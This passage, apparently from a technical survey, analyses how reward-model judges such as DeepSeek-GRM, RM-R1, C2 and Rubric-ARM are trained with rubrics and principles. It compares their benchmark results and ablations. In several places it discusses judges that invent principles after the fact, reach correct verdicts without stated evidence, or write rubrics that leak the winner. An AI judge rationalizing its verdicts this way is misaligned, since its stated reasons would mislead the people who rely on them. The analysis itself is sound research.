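The second stage is GRPO on about 237,000 items. The judge writes new principles, a critique and scores, and a simple rule compares the scores with the label. Let $S_i$ be the score of answer $i$, and let $j$ be the answer that the label marks as best. With two or more answers, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every } i \neq j,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

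With a single answer, the judge earns +1 only if its score matches the labelled score exactly.

Suppose there are two answers and the second is better. Scores of (6, 8) earn +1, but scores of (8, 8) earn −1, because the better answer has to score strictly higher. One of the evaluations printed in the paper ends in this tie.

The rule gives a tie the same reward as (8, 6), which is −1, so a judge that sees no difference between two answers does better by guessing. A guess that is right half the time has an expected reward of 0. This pressure to choose is useful if one answer is better. If the answers are equally good, the judge still learns to find a distinction, and it can easily justify one by writing a principle to fit it.

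The size of the gap doesn't affect the reward, so scores of (7, 8) and (1, 10) both earn +1. The judge's ranking of the losing answers doesn't affect it either. For comparisons, the rule therefore trains the judge to rank the best answer first, but not what a score of 8 should mean.

A judge can reach the right verdict by luck. If it scored answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 10, it would put the better of two answers strictly ahead 45% of the time, but the best of four only about 20% of the time. Labels on items with several answers are therefore a better test of the judge's reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome works for mathematics but is fundamentally inadequate for training generative reward models on pairwise labels.

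### What the reward teaches about principles

GRPO can teach the judge to write better principles, whereas the plans cancel out of the DPO loss in EvalPlanner's printed formulas. In GRPO, each output in a group has its own principles. If a list of principles $P$ leads to the right verdict with probability $c(P)$, its expected reward is

$$c(P)\cdot 1 + \big(1 - c(P)\big)\cdot(-1) = 2c(P) - 1.$$

A list that works 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.6, and one that works 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.2. Over many samples, training makes the first list more likely relative to the second.

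But $c(P)$ measures only how often the judge reaches the right verdict after writing $P$. A list of principles that describes a good answer well gets a high value, and so does one that restates a correct hunch. If the judge would reach the same verdict whatever principles it wrote, $c(P)$ is the same for every list, and the reward has no systematic effect on the principles.

### The KL penalty

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with an extra reward for putting its output in the right format. Liu and colleagues dropped that reward and relied on a strong KL penalty, which is GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Leaving out some details of GRPO, training maximizes

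$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}\right],$$

where $o$ is an evaluation written by the current judge $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy. The second average is the KL divergence. It is zero while the two models agree, and it grows as the judge writes more text that would be unlikely from the reference copy. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

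The team tried values of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08 for the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Training was most stable at 0.08, twice the value in *DeepSeekMath*. When the penalty was too weak, the judge collapsed on some parts of the benchmarks, including the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, and became biased towards certain domains. Even models without this training do well on those chat questions, so the judge was probably losing an ability it already had, perhaps because it had learned behaviour that earned rewards elsewhere in the training data.

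A strong penalty keeps the evaluations in a familiar form, but it doesn't make the judge base its verdict on the principles. The scores are only a few tokens at the end of a long text, so a judge could write the principles the reference copy would have written, choose the winner on other grounds, and incur little penalty.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, observed something similar in another judge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to list the differences between two answers, turn them into a rubric, and judge both answers by it. They then trained one version with GRPO and a KL penalty, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. On pairs where human annotators agreed, its accuracy rose only from 74.5 to 75.1, but the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 10.8% to 22.5%.

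"Matching" here means agreeing with a reference list of reasons written by another language model. Some of the verdicts without matching evidence may have rested on good reasons that weren't on the list. But the list was the same before and after training, so the judge's stated reasons must have agreed with it less after training, while its accuracy stayed the same. Nobody has published the same measurement for DeepSeek-GRM, whose rule also depends only on the result.

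Several methods from 2026 reward the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. Chen and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's differences and criteria match the reference evidence. With this reward, accuracy rose to 77.7 and the rate of unsupported correct verdicts fell to 4.6%. The similarity between the reward and the measure of unsupported verdicts partly explains the fall, but not the higher accuracy. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also multiplies the two rewards, and gives more credit when the judge lists the reasons that people consider central first.

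These methods need reference reasons, which take work to produce. *Judging the Justification* (2026) doesn't need them, because it checks whether a rationale is valid and supports its own verdict. It can therefore rank one correct evaluation above another, whereas DeepSeek-GRM's rule gives both +1.

### What each part of the training adds

Liu and colleagues tested versions of the 27B judge with parts of the method removed. The overall score is the average of four results: RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark that covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores below all come from greedy decoding, in which the judge writes a single evaluation and always picks the most likely next token. They designed the judge to do better when it votes over many evaluations, with a meta reward model to drop the weak ones.

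| Version of the judge | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 69.9 |
| Full method without principles | 67.5 |
| Full method without the rejection-sampled cold start | 68.7 |
| First stage only | 68.8 |
| First stage only, without hinted evaluations | 68.0 |
| First stage only, without unhinted evaluations | 67.4 |
| First stage only, without either kind | 66.1 |
| First stage only, without general instruction data | 63.3 |

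Removing the principles lowers performance by 2.4 points. The judge still writes a critique without them, so the drop is evidence that the principles help beyond what the critique contributes. It doesn't show that the judge uses them as a standard, because writing them also gives the judge more text in which to compare the answers before giving a score, and the experiment doesn't control for that.

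The gains from the two training stages overlap a good deal. A model trained on only the general instruction data scores 66.1. Adding the sampled evaluations raises the score to 68.8, and adding reinforcement learning instead raises it to 68.7. Using both adds only about one more point.

Hinted evaluations were less valuable than unhinted ones, though including them was still better than leaving them out. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts may explain the difference. Removing the general instruction data, which has nothing to do with principles, caused the biggest loss, 5.5 points. A comparison between this judge and one with different instruction data could easily confuse the effect of the principles with the effect of that data.

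Results also differ widely between benchmarks, which the overall score does not show. The next table adds a scalar reward model that the team trained from the same Gemma model.

| Benchmark | First stage only | Full method | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.5 | 86.0 | 81.7 |
| PPE, human preferences | 64.1 | 64.7 | 68.3 |
| PPE, checkable tasks | 59.6 | 59.8 | 66.7 |
| RMB | 67.0 | 69.0 | 57.9 |
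| Overall | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |

Reinforcement learning improved scores on RewardBench and RMB but did almost nothing for checkable tasks. The scalar model, which writes no criteria, beats DeepSeek-GRM on both halves of PPE. It has a lower overall average mainly because of RMB, and would have come first if that benchmark had been left out.

Newer judges score much higher than DeepSeek-GRM. In a comparison in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), the smaller DeepSeek-GRM-16B averages 65.2, while a judge trained on far less data averages 79.4. Better base models probably explain part of that gap.

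### Can the principles carry the verdict with them?

Liu and colleagues also ran the Chat Hard test with principles written by the trained 27B judge. GPT-4o scored 78.1 with these principles, compared with 76.1 with no principles and 77.8 with the filtered ones. This suggests that training taught the 27B judge to write principles good enough to help a different model.

However, the 27B judge writes its principles with both answers in view, so they can also reveal which answer it prefers. In the wine stain example, GPT-4o could probably tell from "gets to the point, 40%" and the two answers which one the 27B judge would choose. If GPT-4o followed that preference, its accuracy would move towards the 27B judge's. The 27B judge scores 78.3 on Chat Hard, almost the same as GPT-4o using the 27B judge's principles.

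That match fits the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, since two judges can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. A better test would look at the pairs that the 27B judge gets wrong and GPT-4o gets right unaided. If the principles reveal the 27B judge's verdict, GPT-4o should get many of those pairs wrong after reading the principles. Another test would have the 27B judge write principles from the query alone, without seeing the responses. Any gain for GPT-4o would then have to come from information about the task in the principles. The gain is also small, at about nine pairs out of 456.

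Chen and colleagues write that when a model can see both answers, it often constructs criteria to defend an intuitive preference. When they prepare training examples, they therefore hide the answers from the model that writes the rubric and give it only the query and a list of how the answers differ.

This is a partial barrier at best. The list quotes passages from both answers and marks each difference as material or immaterial, so the rubric writer already has much of the information needed to pick a winner. The finished judge, like EvalPlanner, also has both full answers in its prompt when it writes its criteria.

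A principle that contains a verdict can still be useful, because if the first judge found a real error, the principle directs the second judge to it. But if the first judge was wrong, the second receives the mistake as a sensible-looking standard.

### Tasks with checkable answers

DeepSeek-GRM does worst on tasks with a definite right answer, such as mathematics problems. It scored 59.8 on the checkable half of PPE, where guessing would score about 50 and the scalar model scored 66.7. When Liu and colleagues gave the judge the reference answer, its score rose to 91.6.

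So the judge can usually identify the right answer when it is given the correct result. Without the reference, it has to find that result itself, and principles don't help much with this. "The final result must be correct, 60%" is a good principle for a mathematics problem, but the judge still has to solve the problem before it can apply the principle. An EvalPlanner plan, by contrast, can include a worked solution. The score of 91.6 is also a poor guide to everyday use, because a developer who has the reference answer can often check the result with a simple program.

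It is less clear why a scalar model does better, since it can't write out a solution. Liu and colleagues suggest that it picks up hidden features of the questions and answers, while a generative judge needs stronger reasoning to examine an answer thoroughly. For instance, wrong solutions may read differently from right ones, and a scalar model can use that pattern without being able to describe it. DeepSeek-GRM writes a critique before it scores, so a faulty check in the critique may lead to a wrong score.

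The team also found that the judge sometimes wrote a suitable principle but failed to apply it, for example when this required a numerical calculation or matching a pattern in the text. Better principles wouldn't fix these failures. The team proposes letting the judge use tools, such as a code interpreter and a search engine, while it writes its critique.

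## Rubric writers and the judges that use them

DeepSeek-GRM can weight its principles and then give a score that doesn't reflect the weights. A judge is less able to do this when it has to answer each criterion of a rubric separately. Some developers have one model write the rubric and judge by it, while others train a separate model that only writes rubrics.

### RM-R1: rubrics for chat, solutions for reasoning

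In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single judge that sorts each request before comparing two answers to it. If the request involves conversation, rewriting or safety, the judge labels it "chat", writes a weighted rubric, explains its choice of criteria, and compares the answers. If the request needs mathematics, code or several steps of inference, the judge labels it "reasoning". It then solves the problem itself, without writing a rubric, and compares both answers with its own solution.

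The team built up the method one part at a time, starting from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, and measured each version on RewardBench.

| Version of the judge | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| + sorting of requests | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
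| + imitation stage first (RM-R1) | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning without rubrics accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Rubrics add 0.6, which could be due to chance. On the reasoning questions, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 86.3 to 94.4. Adding rubrics barely changed it. Sorting the requests then raised it to 96.3, presumably because the judge now solved the problems before comparing the answers. DeepSeek-GRM did worst on the same kind of task.

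In the imitation stage, RM-R1 learns from about 8,700 evaluations by stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models were given the correct label and had to justify it, so this stage has the same risk of rationalization as DeepSeek-GRM's hinted sampling. RM-R1 then trains with GRPO and is rewarded only for the right verdict.

In one example from the RM-R1 paper, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It rejects the first answer partly for listing vision loss, which it classes as untypical. Chen and colleagues present the rubric as high-quality and specific to the question, but its four criteria would suit almost any medical question. The objection to vision loss is also doubtful, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. Giving accuracy the most weight was sensible,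 but applying that criterion correctly still required medical knowledge.

The finished 32B judge averages 81.2 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 77.7 for GPT-4o. Another version, built on a model already trained in long reasoning, gets 91.8% of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs right, up from a previous best of 73%. That gain can't come from rubrics, because RM-R1 doesn't write them for mathematics.

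### Deriving rubrics from a preferred and a rejected answer

RM-R1 has both answers in its prompt when it writes a rubric. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate rubric writer whose prompt contains only the user's request. To create example rubrics for training, they gave a language model a request with a chosen answer and a rejected one (or a longer ranked list), and had it write criteria that explain the ranking. Some criteria are hard rules, which restate explicit demands such as a word limit. The others are principles, which describe more general qualities such as sound reasoning.

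The same model then judges the answers by the new rubric. Four ranked answers make six pairs, and the team discards any rubric that leads the model to the right verdict on fewer than three of them. For the rubrics that remain, only the correctly judged pairs go into the training data. This filter is lenient, because a useless rubric can pass if the model would have chosen correctly without it.

Two copies of Qwen3-8B learn from the surviving data. One learns to write a rubric from the request alone, and the other learns to judge a pair of answers by a given rubric. Because the writer never sees the answers, it can't tailor the criteria to favour one, and developers can reuse a rubric for any number of answers to the same request. But the rubrics it learns from came from a model that did see the answers, so some probably contain criteria that can't be predicted from the request.

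The approach works well when the request contains the deciding criterion. In one test case, the request is for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric writer includes the limit as a hard rule, and the judge rejects the answer that breaks it. Two other judges, which write no rubric, prefer that answer because it is more detailed or vivid.

Rubric-RM, which combines the trained writer and judge, averages 70.1 on ten sets of test pairs, mostly about chat and following instructions. Untrained Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and judge by it, averages 57.7. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to better rubrics, but training also changed the judge, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

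Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, suspected that the OpenRubrics lists were too long, since most have at least seven criteria. They deleted a few criteria at random from each training rubric and retrained the judge, and its accuracy on validation pairs stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%. They concluded that many criteria were redundant, but a judge that paid little attention to its rubric would give the same result.

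To get shorter rubrics, they added a step before the writing. A large model, Qwen3-235B, examines the chosen and rejected answers on the dimensions that matter for the request, such as logical consistency or safety, and must support each finding with quotations. If the request forbids Python and an answer contains a block of Python, the model quotes both. It then condenses both sets of findings into a short rubric, which the team keeps only if it leads to the right verdict.

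An 8B rubric writer trained on examples from just 3,000 requests, with an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge, averages 85.8 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The 32B version of RM-R1, which starts from an older Qwen model, averages 83.5. Training the judge too adds only another 1.2 points to the 8B pair's average.

CDRRM's 85.8 may measure how well its writer judges answers, rather than showing that a good rubric matters more than a trained judge. Going by their loss functions, CDRRM's writer takes both answers as input, unlike Rubric-RM's. It can therefore pick a winner first and choose criteria that favour it, and the untrained judge may largely be repeating the writer's verdict.

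### Splitting and filtering criteria

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* presents recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). Unlike CDRRM, which shortens rubrics, RRD expands an average rubric from about 7 criteria to about 20 without training any model.

RRD starts with a request and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, RRD treats it as too broad and has the model split it. For the wine stain question, "gives a safe method" might become "warns against hot water" and "says to test a hidden patch first".

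Two filters then remove bad criteria. One drops any criterion that favours answers from the weak Llama-3-8B over those from GPT-4o, and the other drops criteria that overlap with existing ones. The cycle stops once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals. The first filter needs no human labels, but it assumes that the stronger model does better on every criterion worth having, so it could drop a fair criterion such as brevity.

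The remaining criteria can still be correlated, so that when one is wrong, others tend to be wrong too. Let $w$ be the weights, $\mu$ a list of how strongly each criterion points to the better answer on average, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the criteria's errors. Slightly simplified, the paper's bound on the chance of a wrong verdict is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right).$$

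If $m$ criteria are equally informative and noisy, and each pair has correlation $\rho$, then with equal weights they are equivalent to $m / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent criteria in this bound. At $\rho = 0.25$, twenty criteria count for about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of them would count for more than four. RRD therefore gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree. It can estimate the correlations without knowing which answers are better.

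The table shows accuracy on 350 pairs from JudgeBench.

| Criteria | GPT-4o as judge | Llama-3.1-405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 64.8 |

Rubrics that the models wrote from the request alone did worse than chance. Ties are a likely cause, because the judge picks an answer only if its total score is higher, and broad criteria often give two answers the same total.

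Some of GPT-4o's large gain may come from a stronger model's answers rather than from better criteria. JudgeBench tests knowledge, mathematics and code, and half the sample answers come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is stronger than GPT-4o. A rubric that draws on those answers can include a correct result that GPT-4o wouldn't have found. Running RRD with only GPT-4o's own sample answers would show how much this matters.

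### What a rubric does to a trained judge

Before designing their own method in *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured the effect of one rubric on one verdict, which none of these experiments does. They used GRPO to train two 8B judges, one from Tulu3-8B-SFT and one from Qwen3-8B, to reason and then choose between two answers without a rubric. They then gave each trained judge rubrics written by the untrained model it came from, which had both answers in its prompt. Each rubric contained a short analysis of the request followed by several yes/no questions.

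On pairs from the hard subset of RM-Bench, giving the judge one random rubric per pair usually barely changed its probability for the better answer. With Tulu3, the rubrics that did have an effect lowered that probability much more often than they raised it.

This could mean that the judges ignored their rubrics, or that the rubrics were poor. To find out, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 score each from 1 to 5. They counted rubrics that scored 4 or 5 as high quality and those that scored 1 or 2 as low quality, then selected 300 pairs with at least one rubric of each kind.

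| Rubric | Tulu3-8B judge | Qwen3-8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| High quality | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Low quality | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The judges do respond to rubrics, and a bad rubric is worse than none. For example, one low-quality rubric is for a request to find the common elements of two arrays without using extra data structures. One of its questions rewards an answer for including a list of results, and another penalizes the same list.

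But Kawabata and Sugawara showed GPT-5 both answers and asked how well each rubric separated the chosen one from the rejected one. They told it to give a 5 only to rubrics that would reliably lead any evaluator to the correct judgment, and a 1 only to those that would lead to a wrong one. The sorting therefore depends partly on the verdict a rubric is likely to produce, not only on its quality as a standard, so some of the gap between 74.7 and 49.3 comes from the sorting itself.

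A rubric that GPT-5 later rated 4 is an extreme example. The user wants the smallest possible sum of two numbers, and the candidate answers are 72 and 120. The rubric's criterion is whether the answer correctly gives 72 or gives an incorrect sum such as 120, so a judge using it doesn't need to do any mathematics. The rubric is useful if 72 is right, as it is here, but only because it gives the judge the verdict.

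### How C2 labels rubrics

C2 trains a rubric writer to produce more good rubrics and a judge to reject bad ones. This training requires labeled rubrics, which Kawabata and Sugawara get from ordinary preference pairs by measuring how each rubric shifts an untrained model's choice.

Let $c$ be the request with its two answers, $l$ the better answer and $\bar{l}$ the worse one. Without a rubric, the model's margin is

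$$m_\emptyset = \log p(l \mid c) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c).$$

A positive margin means that the model favours the better answer. The margin with a rubric $r$ is

$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid c, r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid c, r).$$

A rubric counts as helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$. Kawabata and Sugawara discard everything in between.

Suppose the margin without a rubric is −0.4, so the model gives the better answer a probability of about 40%. The upper threshold is then 0 and the lower one is −0.4.

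| Margin with the rubric | Probability of the better answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 65% | helpful |
| −0.1 | about 48% | discarded |
| −0.9 | about 29% | misleading |

The second rubric makes the right answer more likely, but the model would still choose the wrong one, so the rubric doesn't count as helpful. If the model had initially favored the right answer by a margin of 0.4, the same rubric would count as misleading because it would turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

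For each preference pair, the untrained model writes 16 rubrics, and C2 keeps the helpful one with the highest margin and the misleading one with the lowest. If either kind is missing, C2 samples again up to five times, then drops the pair. From 5,000 preference pairs, this produced 4,903 rubric pairs with Tulu3 and 4,648 with Qwen3.

This is a stricter test than the filter in OpenRubrics, since a rubric has to change the model's margin and can't pass just because the model was already right. However, it rewards a rubric for changing the margin no matter how the rubric does so. A rubric that gives away the right answer will have a very high margin, and C2 selects the rubric with the highest margin.

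### Training the writer and the judge

C2 trains its rubric writer with DPO on pairs of rubrics for the same input, with the helpful rubric preferred over the misleading one. The loss therefore trains the writer directly on what to write. In EvalPlanner's formulas as printed, both texts in a DPO pair share a plan, so the plan cancels out of the loss.

The judge learns through GRPO on three versions of the task: without a rubric, with a helpful one and with a misleading one. When it has a rubric, it must call the rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before it gives its verdict. Its reward is

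$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}},$$

where each part is +1 if correct and −1 if not. With the format right, a correct verdict and a wrong assessment of the rubric earn 0.4, while a wrong verdict and a correct assessment earn −0.2.

When C2 is used, the writer produces one rubric. C2 accepts the judge's verdict if the judge rates the rubric as helpful. If the judge rates it as misleading, C2 discards the verdict and runs the judge again without a rubric. Because of the extra writing and the occasional second run, C2 generates about 2.3 to 2.4 times as much text as a judge without rubrics.

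The judge reads the answers and the rubric together, so it may form a preference and call the rubric misleading when it favors a different answer. The fallback would then preserve the judge's first impression, which helps only when that impression is better than the rubric.

### C2's judging accuracy

The next table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with position-consistent accuracy for JudgeBench.

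| Judge | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3 | 75.0 |
| Trained without rubrics | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| Same judge with self-written rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
| Same judge with rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| C2 | 58.3 | 78.5 |

Simply adding self-written rubrics lowered the Tulu3 judge's average from 55.0 to 52.8 and raised the Qwen3 judge's by 0.9 points. C2 improved on the judges without rubrics by 3.3 and 3.8 points. Its biggest gain was on RM-Bench, where the Qwen3 version's score rose from 81.3 to 87.8.

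With rubrics from Qwen3-32B, the JudgeBench score of the Tulu3 judge, an 8B model, rose from 35.8 to 59.2. Better criteria alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gain on difficult questions of knowledge and mathematics. Qwen3-32B was prompted to work out what an ideal answer needs, so it was probably passing on solutions, or its own verdicts, along with the criteria.

Kawabata and Sugawara checked whether C2 wins only because it uses more computation. They took a vote across 2.5 times as many runs of the judge without rubrics, and C2 still led by about 2 to 3 points on RewardBench.

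They also removed parts of the method and averaged the results over three benchmarks, leaving out JudgeBench. With Qwen3, the full method scores 83.5, compared with 82.0 with an untrained rubric writer and 81.2 with a judge that hasn't learned to assess rubrics. Dropping the misleading rubrics from training lowers the score to 80.7. Learning when to reject a rubric thus seems to help a little more than learning to write one. But none of these variants tests the finished judge without a rubric, so some of C2's gain could come from the judge's more varied training.

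Rejecting rubrics helps most when many are bad. On the 300 selected pairs, Kawabata and Sugawara varied the share of low-quality rubrics from 10% to 90%. The ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3 and mostly good rubrics, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge, perhaps because it rejected rubrics that would have helped.

An annotator who didn't know which writer had produced each rubric checked 160 of them, which gives better evidence about the writing itself. The share without errors rose from 35.0% for untrained Qwen3 to 52.5% for C2's writer. The share of vague rubrics fell from 33.8% to 5.0%, but the share that added requirements beyond the request rose from 12.5% to 18.8%. The list of errors had no category for rubrics that reveal the winner.

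### Training the writer and the judge in turn

C2 labels its rubrics once, using a model that hasn't learned to judge. As the judge improves, a rubric that misled the original model may no longer mislead it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, let the writer and the judge adapt to each other. Their system, Rubric-ARM, starts with two copies of Qwen3-8B that have learned from example rubrics and judgments. It then alternates between two phases of GRPO:

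1. The writer stays fixed and supplies one rubric per pair. The judge earns a reward for choosing the better answer, plus one for addressing every criterion in the required format.
2. The judge stays fixed. The writer produces several rubrics for a request and earns a reward for each one under which the judge chooses the better answer.

In the second phase the judge always picks its most likely next token, so the same input always produces the same verdict. Two rubrics for one pair can therefore receive different rewards only if they lead to different verdicts. This is a cleaner signal than in DeepSeek-GRM, where a list of principles can be rewarded for a verdict the judge would have reached without it. Like Rubric-RM's writer, this rubric writer is given only the request.

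In one printed example, the prompt is a long introduction about real wars followed by the question of whether a thumb war is violent. The rubric writer's first criterion is that the response must address thumb wars directly. The judge rejects an answer that discusses armed conflict and never mentions thumb wars. JudgeLRM, which doesn't write rubrics, chooses that answer.

If the rubric writer and the judge learned at the same time, each would be adapting to a model that keeps changing. Xu and colleagues train the judge first because the writer's training signal is noisier. When the judge trains on a stored rubric, the only randomness in its signal comes from its own verdict. The writer's signal contains that randomness plus the variation between rubrics. Their proof that the writer's signal is noisier assumes that the writer's gradients aren't much smaller than the judge's.

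Rubric-ARM averages 74.8 on the ten test sets used for Rubric-RM, which scores 70.1. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of alternation, because Rubric-RM's writer and judge were fine-tuned separately, without reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison would use a writer and a judge that each get the same amount of reinforcement learning with a fixed partner.

Training the writer before the judge, instead of after it, lowers the average score from 74.8 to 72.4. Most of this drop comes from one test set, the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, where the score falls from 41.9 to 24.4. On the other nine sets the average gap is only 0.8 points, so the case for training the judge first is weaker than it looks from the overall average.

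*RUBRIC-ARROW* applies the same alternation to a judge that scores each answer separately. The judge averages 73.1 on the ten sets, up from 69.3 before the alternating stage. Here too, the comparison shows that reinforcement learning helps, but not how much of the gain comes from alternating.

### Scores from separate criteria

A judge that scores answers separately often produces ties. If it checks each answer against five yes-or-no criteria and two answers each satisfy four, they get the same score. *RUBRIC-ARROW* tested a pipeline in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged by them. The pipeline averaged 71.3 when the judge compared the two answers directly but only 42.1 when it scored them separately.

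Rubric-ARROW reduces ties by using the judge's confidence. For criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, it takes the probabilities that the judge assigns to "true" and "false" and computes

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}})}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose two answers both pass three equally weighted criteria. The judge gives the first answer "true" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the second 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. With yes/no verdicts they would tie, but when scored from these probabilities they get about 0.63 and 0.77, so the second wins.

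These scores can also be used to train the judge from preference pairs. The judge scores each answer several times. Each score for the better answer earns a reward if it exceeds the worse answer's average, and each score for the worse answer earns a reward if it falls below the better answer's average. Using an average reduces the effect of chance. If the true gap between the answers equals the standard deviation of a single score, comparing two single scores ranks the answers correctly 76% of the time, while comparing a single score with an average of eight does so about 83% of the time.

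The rubric writer gets a reward when the better answer scores higher under its rubric, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. Without this penalty, the overall average falls from 73.1 to 72.3.

The evidence for using confidence to break ties is mixed. Yes/no scoring left 140 of 488 pairs tied on InfoBench and 115 of 444 on IFBench, two tests of instruction following. *RUBRIC-ARROW* compares its method with a control that replaces the judge's probabilities with random ones, which also overturns many correct verdicts. A fairer control would keep the yes/no scores and break only the ties at random.

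By that standard, the confidence scores get 84% of InfoBench pairs right, compared with an expected 78% when coin flips break the ties. On IFBench the figures are 71% and 70%. The judge's confidence is therefore informative about the tied pairs on InfoBench, but on IFBench nearly all the benefit comes from having any tie-breaker.

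## Whether self-written criteria make verdicts more accurate

Suppose a judge gets 50% of a set of answer pairs right with no rubric, 60% with its own rubric, and 85% with one that a person wrote. Its own rubric helps, but much less than the human one. A developer deciding whether to add a rubric step needs the comparison with no rubric. The comparison with human rubrics shows how much better the judge's rubrics could be, and comparing trained rubric writers with prompted ones shows whether training closes some of that gap. Research papers often don't separate these three comparisons.

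### A benchmark with human criteria

*RubricBench* makes the first two comparisons with the same judges and pairs. Its 1,147 pairs come from existing preference data such as HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2. Chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, code and STEM about 24% each, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%.

The team chose hard pairs. In some, the request has several requirements, including unstated ones, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents. In others, the worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. The team also kept pairs on which judge models made two or more reasoning errors.

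Experts then wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they preferred, as DeepSeek-GRM or RM-R1 can. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most merged lists had four to six criteria.

Each judge ran with no criteria, with criteria it had written from the request, and with the human criteria.

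| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria | Gain from own | Further gain from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 6.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 3.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 4.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 1.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 2.4 | 24.9 |
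| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 3.1 | 22.1 |

### Own criteria against none

All seven judges did better with their own criteria, but five gained less than 5 points. With 1,147 pairs, a gain of two or three points for a single judge could be due to chance. All seven are less likely to have improved by chance, although they judged the same pairs and so aren't independent tests. The typical gain is close to the 2.4 points that DeepSeek-GRM lost without its principles.

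DeepSeek-v3.2's gain of 19 points is the exception, and the choice of pairs explains much of it. When a benchmark consists largely of pairs that mislead ordinary judging, almost any change of procedure will raise the score. Without criteria, this judge scored 38.8%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so 11 of the 19 points only bring it up to chance. Reversing all its original verdicts would have given 61.2%, more than it scored with its own criteria.

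In an ordinary set of pairs, the longer answer is often the better one, so a judge's bias toward long answers causes fewer wrong verdicts. Self-written criteria would probably improve accuracy less on such a set.

The gain also depends on the prompt used to generate the criteria. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 50.4, 53.8 and 57.8 with three different rubric-writing prompts, and the table uses the best of them. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 56.6 and 58.1 with three such prompts, compared with 56.4 without criteria.

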